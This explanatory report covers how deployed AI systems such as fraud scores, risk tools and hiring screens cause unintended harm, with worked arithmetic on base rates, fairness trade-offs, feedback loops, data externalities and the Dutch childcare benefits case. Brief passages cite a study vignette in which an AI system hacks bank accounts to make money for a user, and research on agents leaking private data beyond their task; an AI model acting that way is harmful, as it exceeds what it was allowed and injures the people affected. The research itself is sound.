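# Unintended harms from deployed AI systems to privacy, rights and collective welfare

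## What counts as an unintended harm

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to rank benefit claims, match faces, recommend posts, screen job applicants and answer questions. Some of these uses harm people without anyone intending it. A system may expose a private fact, help stop a payment that someone was entitled to, or leave a whole group slightly worse off. Statisticians, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists study such harms, but they do not always mean the same thing by "harm".

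In an invented example, Ruth cleans offices for two employers, her hours change every week, and she claims housing benefit. The agency that pays her uses a fraud model, software trained on past investigations, to score every claim from 0 to 1. It investigates every claim that scores above 0.80 and withholds payment in the meantime. Ruth's claim scores 0.83, and an official confirms the suspension without opening her file. Seven weeks later, a colleague opens the file and finds that the claim was correct, but by then Ruth is behind with her rent.

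The fraud model is an AI system, meaning software that infers scores, decisions, recommendations, text or actions from data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, also use inference to distinguish AI systems from other software. The definition covers a fraud detector that has learned from labelled transactions, but not a database query that follows fixed, human-written rules or a forecast that repeats last week's average. Fixed rules can harm a claimant just as much, so later chapters include a few, labelled as such.

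The model that scored Ruth was in deployment, meaning it was used on real people or in real institutions rather than in testing. Her 0.83 is a risk score, a number that ranks how likely some outcome is, and the agency acts on scores above a threshold of 0.80. How often it acts against the wrong person depends on three other quantities. Suppose the agency handles 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong. The base rate, the share of a population that really has the trait in question, is then 2%. The model flags 1,600 of the wrong claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 correct ones, so the false positive rate, the share of correct claims it flags, is 5%. That makes 6,500 flagged claims, and about three in four of the people under investigation made a correct claim. Precision, the share of flagged people who really have the trait, is therefore about 25%.

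In general, with *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of wrong claims that the model catches and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = *b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If one claim in five were wrong, the same model would have a precision of 80%. An agency that publishes only its false positive rate therefore tells the public very little about how many of the people it suspects are innocent. If the agency raised the threshold, the model might flag 1% of the correct claims and catch half of the wrong ones. It would then wrongly flag 980 people like Ruth instead of 4,900, but miss 1,000 wrong claims instead of 400. Unless the model is perfect, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, so someone at the agency has to decide how many of each to accept.

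### Accident, misuse and structure

Ruth's seven weeks could have had different causes. The software might have read her monthly pay as weekly pay. That would be an accident, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. An official with a grudge might instead have entered false data to raise her score. That would be misuse, the use of a system by someone who means to cause the harm. Misuse is outside the subject of this report except where it is easily confused with an accident.

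Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their essay because they thought these two categories missed a great deal. Ruth could be left unable to pay her rent even if the model did exactly what its developer specified and everyone involved had a defensible reason for their actions. The agency might have bought the model because its budget no longer covered enough investigators. The official might trust it because four hundred files are waiting. Lawmakers might have allowed the agency to withhold payments because it can rarely recover money once it has paid out. Such harm is structural, meaning that the technology changes people's circumstances and incentives. The essay's example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On one prominent but disputed reading, the railways helped to bring on the war even though they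 worked as planned.

The practical test is whether the risk would change if one person behaved better. A more careful engineer would prevent an accident, and a wrongdoer who was deterred would not commit the misuse. If the risk would stay about the same no matter who was in that position, the cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow.

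Real cases rarely fit neatly into one category. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Nobody intended the death, but both "accident" and "structure" seem to understate the engineers' responsibility for it.

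Commenters have a similar disagreement under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum post about existential risk. One places negligent harm between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that for a deployed product the word "accident" hardly excuses anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

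Unintended harm here means harm that neither the developer, the deployer nor the user aimed at, whether or not they could have foreseen it. It includes harm from negligence, where someone should have checked for a danger and did not, and harm from a danger that someone saw and ignored. Calling a harm unintended therefore does not clear anyone of fault, and a negligent party may still owe compensation. Staff at Ruth's agency, for example, know from simple arithmetic that the model will flag thousands of correct claims a year, though they don't know whose. The harm is still unintended because the agency's plan would work better without the false flags. This reasoning is harder to apply when officials continue after repeated warnings, and the hardest case is Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme.

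The AI Act uses "misuse" more broadly than this section does. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to cover any use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. An official who treats a score as a verdict, against the instructions, commits misuse in that sense even if they mean no harm. Under the narrower meaning above, the result is an unintended harm.

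### Privacy, rights and collective welfare

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, follows the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as "a wrongful setback to or thwarting of an interest", which includes breaches of rights. Because the setback must be wrongful, a claimant who loses money when an agency detects and stops his false claim has not been harmed. The setback must also have happened, whereas some definitions of an "AI incident" include near misses (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

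Privacy is the hardest to define of the interests that AI systems can harm, because the same fact can be harmless when one person knows it and ruinous when another does. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, tied privacy to the norms of particular settings. Medicine, school and the tax office each have their own norms about who may share what with whom, and a flow of information that breaks those norms violates what she calls contextual integrity. Privacy in this sense does not depend on secrecy. A tenant who gives her landlord details of her finances loses no privacy, since both sides expect her to share them.

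*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five things needed to describe an information flow completely: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which it passes, such as consent, confidence or a judge's warrant. In one hypothetical case, the US Census Bureau shares its raw data with the immigration service. The people and their answers are the same, but the sender is now the Bureau instead of the households, and the recipient is the immigration service instead of the Bureau. The condition has also changed, because households gave their answers in confidence. A definition of privacy based only on how sensitive each answer is would not capture these changes.

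A broken norm establishes harm only provisionally. Nissenbaum then weighs the interests of those affected, the ethical and political values at stake, and the purposes of the setting. A doctor's report of an infectious disease to health officials can be acceptable even if the patient objects, because it serves the purposes of medicine. She starts by presuming in favour of established norms, and she anticipates the objection that these may only reflect what suited the powerful. She replies, with more hope than proof, that the weighing will expose bad norms as readily as it defends good ones.

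AI systems are hard to fit into the theory because they produce information that nobody sent. Nissenbaum traces the problem to the database matching of the 1980s, when officials could compare a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees and identify suspected fraudsters, which neither list could do alone. Ruth's score comes from a later form of that technique. Software agents, which carry out tasks across a user's applications, may also leak information simply by including more than the task calls for, as *Capable but Careless* (2026) describes. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) found that language models in simulated conversations passed private information both to its rightful recipients and to people who had no claim to it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes continuing disagreement over whether contextual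 integrity should be revised, supplemented or replaced to deal with such agents.

The rights that come up most in the evidence are non-discrimination, fair procedure, social security, liberty and reputation. All of them have a basis in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) drew on the Declaration, other charters and a repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues to sort harms into nine categories and 69 subcategories. Ruth's right to social security suffers when her money stops. If the agency's letter gives no reasons that she can answer, she is also denied a fair procedure, even if her claim was wrong. A fraud marker on her file affects her reputation, and a prosecution would put her liberty at risk. There may also be discrimination if the model flags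 correct claims from migrants, for example, more often than correct claims from others. This can happen without any data on nationality if the model uses a proxy, a neutral feature such as irregular pay that stands in for the protected one.

Harm to collective welfare has no single victim. Smuha uses the example of a biased face recognition system to separate individual, collective and societal harm. A person of colour whom the system treats wrongly suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such wrongs to everyone in the same position. Societal harm is a setback to everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including the interest of people the system never scans. A sceptic might reply that a society consists of its members, so any loss to it must ultimately be a loss to them.

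Smuha's case for the category rests largely on how courts work. EU law relies mostly on individuals to complain, and an individual may not know that a system was involved, may find the loss too small to be worth a lawsuit, or may have consented to the practice. Societal effects also often appear late and build up from the conduct of many organisations, each of which contributed little. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, finds the same gap in EU rules for the cumulative effects of lawful systems. In later chapters, "collective harm" means harm to a group, market or shared resource that may be too small or too spread out for any one person to notice or prove. This includes much of what Smuha calls societal harm.

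### What it takes to say that a system caused a harm

Saying that the model harmed Ruth means comparing her seven weeks with some other course of events. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) sets out the most widely accepted philosophical account, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. The legal "but-for" test for causation has the same structure. It is hard to say what would have happened to Ruth without the model, because the agency would almost certainly still have checked claims.

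If it had picked 6,500 claims at random, about 6,370 of them would have been correct, compared with 4,900 under the model, and investigators would have caught about 130 wrong claims instead of 1,600. The model therefore wrongly flags nearly 1,500 fewer people than random selection would. But it flagged Ruth, who would have had only a 6.5% chance of being picked at random. The system can reduce the number of false suspicions and still make her worse off. It also shifts the burden onto people with irregular pay, which random selection would not do.

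*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm by comparison with a default. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the person. Roughly, an event harms someone when it causes an outcome whose utility is below a chosen default. In one example, a hospital uses a system that reads brain scans more accurately than humans do overall. The system misses a patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with a human diagnosis, after which the patient would probably have lived. The hospital answers that using the system is the best policy, so the comparison should include only outcomes possible under that policy. The two sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about harm because they choose different defaults. Beckers and colleagues count it as a merit of their definition that it identifies this source of disagreement.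 Measurement cannot settle the question until someone has defended a choice of default.

The simple but-for test also misses harms that something else would have caused anyway. If an older check would have stopped Ruth's payment the next day, she would have been hardly better off without the model, so the test doesn't count the model as a cause. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets us hold fixed what actually happened elsewhere (here, that the older check never stopped the payment) and ask what would have happened if the model had not flagged her. Ruth would have been paid, so under this definition the model is a cause.

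"The model" is also shorthand for several people's decisions. Article 3 of the AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. In Ruth's case, the developer chose past investigations as training data, the agency as deployer set the threshold, the official confirmed the suspension without reading it, and the law allowed the agency to withhold money before establishing anything. If any one of these had been different, she might have had her rent on time, so all four are causes under the but-for test, which does not rank them.

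Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 participants a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the system's causal role at 80.4 on average and the user's at 42.2. In one version of a second study, the user ordered the hacking, and participants rated the user higher, at 82 compared with 62.2 for the system. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants judged the developer highly causal and held the user less responsible, but did not hold the system less responsible. Short stories about a bank theft are very different from cases in a benefits office. The findings are still relevant to real disputes because judgments of legal causation often rest on common sense, and people seem ready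 to treat software as a culprit in its own right.

### Kinds of evidence

Studies of unintended harm differ in which part of such a story they can reach.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Theory | Under what conditions can a system that works as specified still do harm? |
| Official inquiries | What did an institution do, who knew about it, and when? |
| Individual cases | By what steps did this person come to harm? |
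| Audits (systematic examinations of particular systems) | Whom does this system flag or pass over, and how often wrongly? |
| Laboratory tests | What can a model reveal or infer about people under controlled conditions? |
| Experiments with people | Does use of a system change what people believe, feel or decide? |
| Population studies | Did prices, hiring or shared knowledge change as systems spread? |
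| Incident databases and surveys | Which harms do people report, and how many say that they have suffered one? |

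## Theory: how a system that works as specified can still do harm

Statisticians, computer scientists and economists have worked out several ways a system like Ruth's fraud model can do what its developer specified and still leave people worse off. Their models reduce a benefits office or a labour market to a few quantities, so readers can see which assumption produces the harm and try changing it. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented unless a source is named.

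### Rare traits

Because few claims at Ruth's agency were wrong, about three in four of the people it flagged had made a correct claim. An agency with a higher base rate can have the same problem. Suppose it pays benefits to 30,000 people, 1,500 of whom (5%) are breaking the rules, and its model catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The model then flags 1,050 people correctly and 2,850 wrongly, a precision of 27%.

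Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, explains such results with the likelihood ratio. This is the share of people with the trait whom a system flags, divided by the share of people without it whom it flags. By Bayes' theorem,

odds that a flag is right = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The agency's model has a likelihood ratio of 70/10, or 7. The odds that a claimant is in breach are 1 to 19 before a flag and 7 to 19 after one, which is again a probability of 27%. For half of flags to be right, the ratio would have to reach 19, or 99 if only 1% of claimants were in breach. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it leaves claimants in the same order.

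Pollanen applies this to the tools that US courts use to judge whether a defendant, if released before trial, will be arrested for a violent felony. In most jurisdictions 2% to 5% of released defendants are, and Pollanen puts the likelihood ratios of current tools at roughly 2 to 6. With a base rate of 3% and a ratio of 4, a "high risk" flag is right about one time in nine. These base rates come from released defendants, and the ones whom judges keep in jail may be more dangerous. Pollanen responds that even if the base rate were doubled to 6%, a tool would need a ratio of about 16 for its flags to be right half the time.

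The same problems arise outside software. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a lie-detector test more accurate than any real one. A threshold that catches eight of the spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees, while one that fails only 39 loyal employees lets eight spies pass. In medicine, *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* describes a prenatal screening test whose precision is 2% among young mothers and 34% in a high-risk group. Pollanen's bound also holds for human judgement, so replacing the model with officials would help only if the officials had better information.

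A better defence of the agency is that a flag only starts an inquiry. The National Research Council recommended treating a failed polygraph test that way, if agencies used the test at all, and pointed out that doctors who screen for rare conditions usually have a more accurate second test. In the invented agency, a second check as accurate as the model would keep 735 of the correct flags and 285 of the wrong ones, raising precision to 72%, but only if its errors were unrelated to the model's. An official who already knows the score and looks at the same irregular payslips that raised it may repeat the model's mistake.

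The inquiry can also harm people before it reaches a result, as it harmed Ruth. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) similarly argues that in the mass screening of passengers, a false flag exposes people to breaches of privacy and data protection even if the system is extremely accurate.

### Proxy targets

The calculation for the 30,000 claimants took for granted that someone knows who is in breach. An agency usually knows only whom its investigators have caught, and it trains its model on that. The records then serve as a proxy target, a measurable quantity that the model learns to predict in place of the one that matters. If investigators never record a breach that did not happen,

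recorded rate = true rate × chance that a breach gets onto the record

In a hypothetical example, two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 claimants and a true breach rate of 5%. Investigators have checked 40% of claimants in North and 10% in South, choosing them at random and finding every breach among those they checked. The records therefore show 200 breaches in North and 50 in South. If the developer labels all other claims "correct", the model will learn a risk of 2% for North and 0.5% for South. These rates match the records, but the model will treat people in North as four times as risky as people in South when their true risk is the same. Testing the model on records the developer had set aside would not expose the error, because those records reflect the same uneven checking.

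The harm comes more from uneven checking than from infrequent checking. If investigators had checked 25% of claimants in both districts, the model would have estimated the risk at 1.25% in each, which is far too low but ranks nobody unfairly. The developer could also train the model only on claimants whom investigators had checked. That would recover the true 5% here because investigators chose claimants at random, but this remedy too would fail if they followed hunches.

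Proxy targets appear wherever the outcome that matters is hard to measure. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities used to plan patrols, predicts where police will record incidents, because its only data are recorded incidents. The hiring company pymetrics scores job applicants on how they play online games. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), it trains each model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random profiles in its database. The model therefore scores applicants on their resemblance to current staff, which may or may not predict how well they would do the job. The chapter on audits covers two further cases, a health-care system that predicted cost in place of illness and Amsterdam's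 welfare model.

Uneven records can also distort a model's inputs. In an illustration by Pollanen, two groups commit violent offences at the same rate, 3%, but police watch one group more closely. The system counts ten markers, such as earlier arrests. Among people who will not offend, each marker is present in 15% of the lightly policed group and 35% of the heavily policed one. The system flags 62.4% of future offenders in both groups. But of all the people it flags, 64% go on to offend in the lightly policed group, compared with 11% in the heavily policed one.

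That sixfold gap depends on numbers Pollanen chose and on the assumption that future offenders look alike in both groups. When Pollanen makes markers somewhat more common among the heavily policed offenders, the gap narrows to about fivefold. Real data from Broward County, Florida, on COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, fit the pattern. Black defendants there had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violent offences. Pollanen does not claim that policing caused the difference.

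Proxies can be defended on the grounds that there is often nothing better to train on. A caseworker's sense of who looks suspicious also comes from the cases she happened to handle, and an employer who interviews without software may prefer people like the current staff. An outsider who knows what a model was trained to predict can at least ask what that target leaves out, which is much harder to do with a person's hunch.

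### Fairness criteria that conflict

COMPAS was also at the centre of the best-known dispute about fairness in risk scores. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk score was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both findings in the Broward County data and showed that the second makes something like the first unavoidable. The reason is an identity that holds for any system that divides people into flagged and unflagged:

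FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, *p* is the base rate, and PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses. The identity follows from these definitions. The share of the population that the system flags correctly is *p* × (1 − FNR). Multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags for each correct one, gives the share that it flags wrongly. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share without the trait, gives the FPR.

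Suppose a system predicts a trait in two groups of 10,000 people, and 10% of the first group and 20% of the second have the trait. In both groups, half the people the system flags have the trait, and it misses 30% of the people who have it.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 700 | 1,400 |
| Wrong flags | 700 | 1,400 |
| People without the trait | 9,000 | 8,000 |
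| False positive rate | 7.8% | 17.5% |

An innocent member of the second group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the first, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were the same for both groups, the identity would give a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

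The agency could require equal error rates instead. If the system caught 70% of those with the trait in each group and wrongly flagged 7.8% of the rest, precision would be 50% in the first group and 69% in the second. An official with two flagged files, one from each group, would then have a reason to be more suspicious of the person from the second group, which the agency did not intend.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that of the people in a group who score 0.3, 30% have the trait being predicted. People with the trait must have the same average score in both groups, and people without the trait must also have the same average score in both groups. A method can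 meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the trait is equally common in both groups.

The core of the proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the trait. Let *x* be the average score of people without the trait and *y* the average score of people with it. For groups with base rates of 10% and 20%, this gives

0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 0.1

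0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.2

The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both equations. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which describes a system that never errs. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and many pairs of values would satisfy both. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a method can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if it is close to one of these two exceptions.

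The theorem applies equally to a panel of human judges, so it doesn't justify getting rid of software. It also doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. Chouldechova connects the error rates to harm by considering what happens after someone is flagged. If a flag stops payments for seven weeks, people without the trait lose an average of about half a week in the first group and 1.2 weeks in the second. If a flag leads to an offer of help, the higher rate of mistaken flags may benefit the second group.

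The base rates also need scrutiny. In the example of North and South, uneven checks produced a fourfold difference in recorded base rates between two districts with identical claimants. If an agency defended unequal error rates by citing different base rates, that difference might only reflect its own past choices about where to check.

### Feedback loops

An uneven record does more damage when the system's output determines where new entries come from. Ensign and colleagues model this kind of feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls.

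A town has one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a ball for each crime on record, red for A and black for B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. The chance of finding a crime there equals the area's true crime rate. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, although the crime rate is 10% in both areas. Over the next hundred days the officer can expect to visit A about 60 times and find six crimes, and to visit B about 40 times and find four. The urn now holds 66 red balls and 44 black, so the record still puts 60% of crime in A. More data will not correct the mistake, because the model records only the number of crimes found and not the rate per visit, which was the same in both areas. The long-run split depends on chance,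 and if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split between the areas is equally likely.

Unequal crime rates make the outcome more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%. Their standard is that patrols should match each area's share of crime, which would give B 52%.

This proof describes the limit, which may take a very long time to reach. In a calculation based on averages, an urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour needs more than a trillion black balls before the officer spends nine days in ten in B. The drift is faster when the gap between areas is wider or the system discards old records. One simulation used estimates of drug crime in two regions of Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round. By the end of 1,000 simulated days, every patrol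 was going to the busier region, whose proper share of patrols was 56.7%.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby, and this weakens the loop considerably. If reports and police discoveries count equally, then under the model's equation about 60% of patrols go to the busier Oakland region, which is only about three percentage points off the correct share. The calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, but Ensign and colleagues cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

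The proposed remedy is to discard some of the crimes that police discover. If patrols go to A 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes that officers find in A and 10% of those that they find in B. When crime rates are equal, A and B then contribute equally to the record, because 90% × 10% equals 10% × 90%. With this filter, the proportions in the urn approach the true ratio of crime. The filter changes only the data, so a police force could apply it without access to the software's code. In simulations of PredPol, it brought the predictions close to the correct shares, though they remained noisy. But the filter depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go, and it may fail if they look harder in one area than in the other.

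A police chief who sends patrols wherever last year's arrests were highest creates the same loop without a computer. The problem also occurs outside policing. An employer sees how well people perform only if it hires them, and a benefits agency finds errors only in the claims it checks. Ruth's agency could learn the true error rates by investigating some claims at random, but most of the people it investigated this way would have done nothing wrong.

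### Data externalities

A system can also expose something about a person who has disclosed nothing, if similar people have disclosed enough for the system to infer it. This is one form of the problem Nissenbaum raised about information that nobody sent. It differs from memorisation, in which a model stores pieces of its training data. The chapter on laboratory tests covers memorisation.

Suppose Ruth has a sister, Ana, and a platform wants to predict some trait of theirs, such as how much they will spend next year. Measure the trait so that its variance, the usual measure of spread, is 1, and let the sisters' values have a correlation *ρ* of 0.8. If the platform knows nothing about either sister, its uncertainty about Ruth has variance 1. Once Ana discloses her own value exactly, and assuming the traits follow a joint normal distribution,

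remaining variance for Ruth = 1 − *ρ*² = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

Ana's disclosure reduces the variance of the platform's error about Ruth by 64%. The typical error falls by only 40%, from 1 to 0.6. Real data are rarely this exact. If half the variance in what Ana discloses is noise, the error variance for Ruth falls by 32% instead.

In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) use the noisy version to study what happens when platforms pay for data with money or free services. They call the reduction in variance "leaked information". A data externality is the harm that one person's disclosure does to another, and they show that it lowers the price of everyone's data. Once Ana has sold her data, Ruth has less privacy left to protect and will accept less for her own. The same is true for Ana if Ruth sells.

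Suppose a unit of leaked information is worth 1 to the platform, and each sister values a unit of her own privacy at 2. If only one sister sold her data, she would need a payment of 1.0. If the platform buys from both, each will accept 0.55. The platform then pays 1.10 for information worth 1.19 to it and makes a small profit. Each sister receives 0.55 for privacy she values at 1.19, so both are worse off than if neither had sold, even though both agreed to the sale.

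The result depends on Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that the platform can steer its users to the outcome it prefers. At a price of 0.55, Ruth would refuse to sell if she expected Ana to refuse, so the model has a second stable outcome in which neither sister sells. The assumption seems plausible for millions of strangers who have no way to agree on a boycott, but less so for two sisters, who could talk to each other.

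In the model, every sale of data is a gain when everyone values their privacy at less than the information is worth to the platform, even if people's data are correlated. Harm arises when someone who cares a great deal about privacy resembles other people, including people who care little and always sell, because their data reveal information about her. If her losses are large enough, society would be better off with no data market. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

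As a remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues propose an intermediary that transforms each person's data to remove its correlation with other people's before the platform receives it. Individual consent cannot do this, since Ana's consent covers her own data and Ruth has nothing to refuse. The amount of harm data markets do is harder to estimate because it depends on how highly people value their privacy. The evidence on that is mixed, because people often say they value privacy but do little to protect it.

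### Correlated errors

An applicant is qualified for vacancies at ten employers, each of which has a 0.2 chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same screening system and it judges her the same way every time, the chance is 0.2.

She can expect two wrongful rejections in either case. The shared system makes no more errors than the independent employers do, but its errors all fall on the same people. Splitting the ten employers between two unrelated systems would lower the chance that all ten reject her to 4%.

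A shared system may well be more accurate than ten separate recruiters, which is the usual argument for it. Suppose it wrongly rejects only 10% of qualified applicants. The average number of wrongful rejections per qualified applicant falls from two to one, but one in ten is now rejected for every job.

When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar systems, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Real hiring seems to fall between fully independent decisions and identical ones. Bommasani and colleagues found that, among people who applied to ten positions, pymetrics recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. By contrast, the results of an earlier study of large US employers were consistent with independent decisions.

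Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that arithmetic like the ten-employer example is misleading. Independence looks better in the example partly because the employers can accept more people in total. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share a system. In a real labour market, an employer that loses its favourite candidate to a rival moves down its list, so the runner-up at one firm may be hired by another.

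Hedden and Raghavan consider a case with three candidates, two firms and random rankings. Each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones. They add that a single system may make discrimination easier to find and fix, because its ranking leads directly to the outcome.

This objection is strong for jobs, where places are limited. It is weaker where an institution can accept everyone who passes a threshold, as with eligibility for a benefit or, to some extent, a loan. In those cases, wrongly rejecting one person does not free a place for another, and a shared error can exclude people without any compensating gain.

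The decisions may also be worse. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that hire one person each, in random order, from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or buy a ranking from a single vendor. Both kinds of ranking contain errors, but the vendor's is more accurate than either recruiter's.

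They prove that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, each firm can do better by using the vendor's ranking whatever the other does, even though the two people hired are then worse on average than if both firms had relied on their own recruiters. This happens because of the firm that hires second. If it uses the same ranking, it has to take the next name on a list whose errors have already influenced the first choice, whereas its own recruiter would assess the remaining candidates afresh. A small gain in accuracy may not make up for losing that second opinion.

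The loss can be modest. It is about 4% in one of their examples, which has three candidates. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average quality of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The effect is not confined to algorithms, since employers who all trust the same exam results would also miss the same people.

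Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of systems uses more information than a single one. They suggest that a system that combines many different ones could do at least as well, though they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice. If all ten employers used that combined system, it would still reject the same applicant ten times.

Changing the assumptions about error can remove or reverse the loss in the two-firm model. With one standard way of generating noisy rankings, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With another, and 15 candidates, the firm that hires second does better with the shared ranking than with an equally accurate recruiter of its own. Models like this can show that a harm is possible and, once the assumptions are fixed, whether a change will increase or reduce it. Finding out how often the harm occurs and how large it is requires measurements, and institutions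 do not always publish the ones needed. Pollanen notes that validation studies of pretrial tools typically report how well a tool ranks people, but rarely how often its high-risk flags are right.

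## Official inquiries: false debts and fraud accusations

Regulators, courts and commissions of inquiry can demand an institution's internal files, question officials and compare what happened with what the public heard at the time. They have examined several governments' use of software to look for overpaid or fraudulent benefits. The best-known cases are from the Netherlands, Australia and the US state of Michigan, and a fourth, in South Africa, is still before the courts. Only the Dutch system clearly learned from data, while the other three ran mainly on fixed rules.

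### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for low-income households. It pays in advance and settles the account after the year ends, which helps parents but leaves the scheme open to abuse. From 2011 politicians pressed the benefits office, a division of the tax administration, to focus on fraud. The pressure grew after a gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

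In 2013 the office began to use a "risk classification model". The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model and described how it worked in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model then scored new applications and changes from 0 to 1, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between home and nursery. Each month staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, which in principle included everything above 0.8, the same threshold as in Ruth's invented case. The official who opened a file could not see which indicators had produced its score. During a check, the office could withhold the payment, and it usually asked the parent for documents.

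One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The office fed nationality into the model directly rather than through a proxy, but only as a yes or no, so a person with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch. The office said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the authority could confirm this only from March 2016 because nobody had documented the earlier training runs. The office removed the indicator in October 2018, saying that citizenship no longer helped to predict errors.

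The director of the benefits office defended the indicator by pointing out that foreign citizenship alone never produced a high score, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found its use unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign parent who lives lawfully in the Netherlands has the same right to the benefit as a Dutch parent. The office could have had the model check directly whether an applicant had that right, as a Dutch citizen, a registered EU citizen or the holder of a valid residence permit. Instead, a parent from Ghana with a valid permit started with a higher risk score than a Dutch neighbour in the same position. The authority added that data processing can discriminate even when nobody intends it to.

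The finance minister said the indicator was added to the model because of what staff had found in earlier checks. It is not known whether those checks fell more heavily on foreign parents. If they did, the model had the same flaw as the one trained on North and South.

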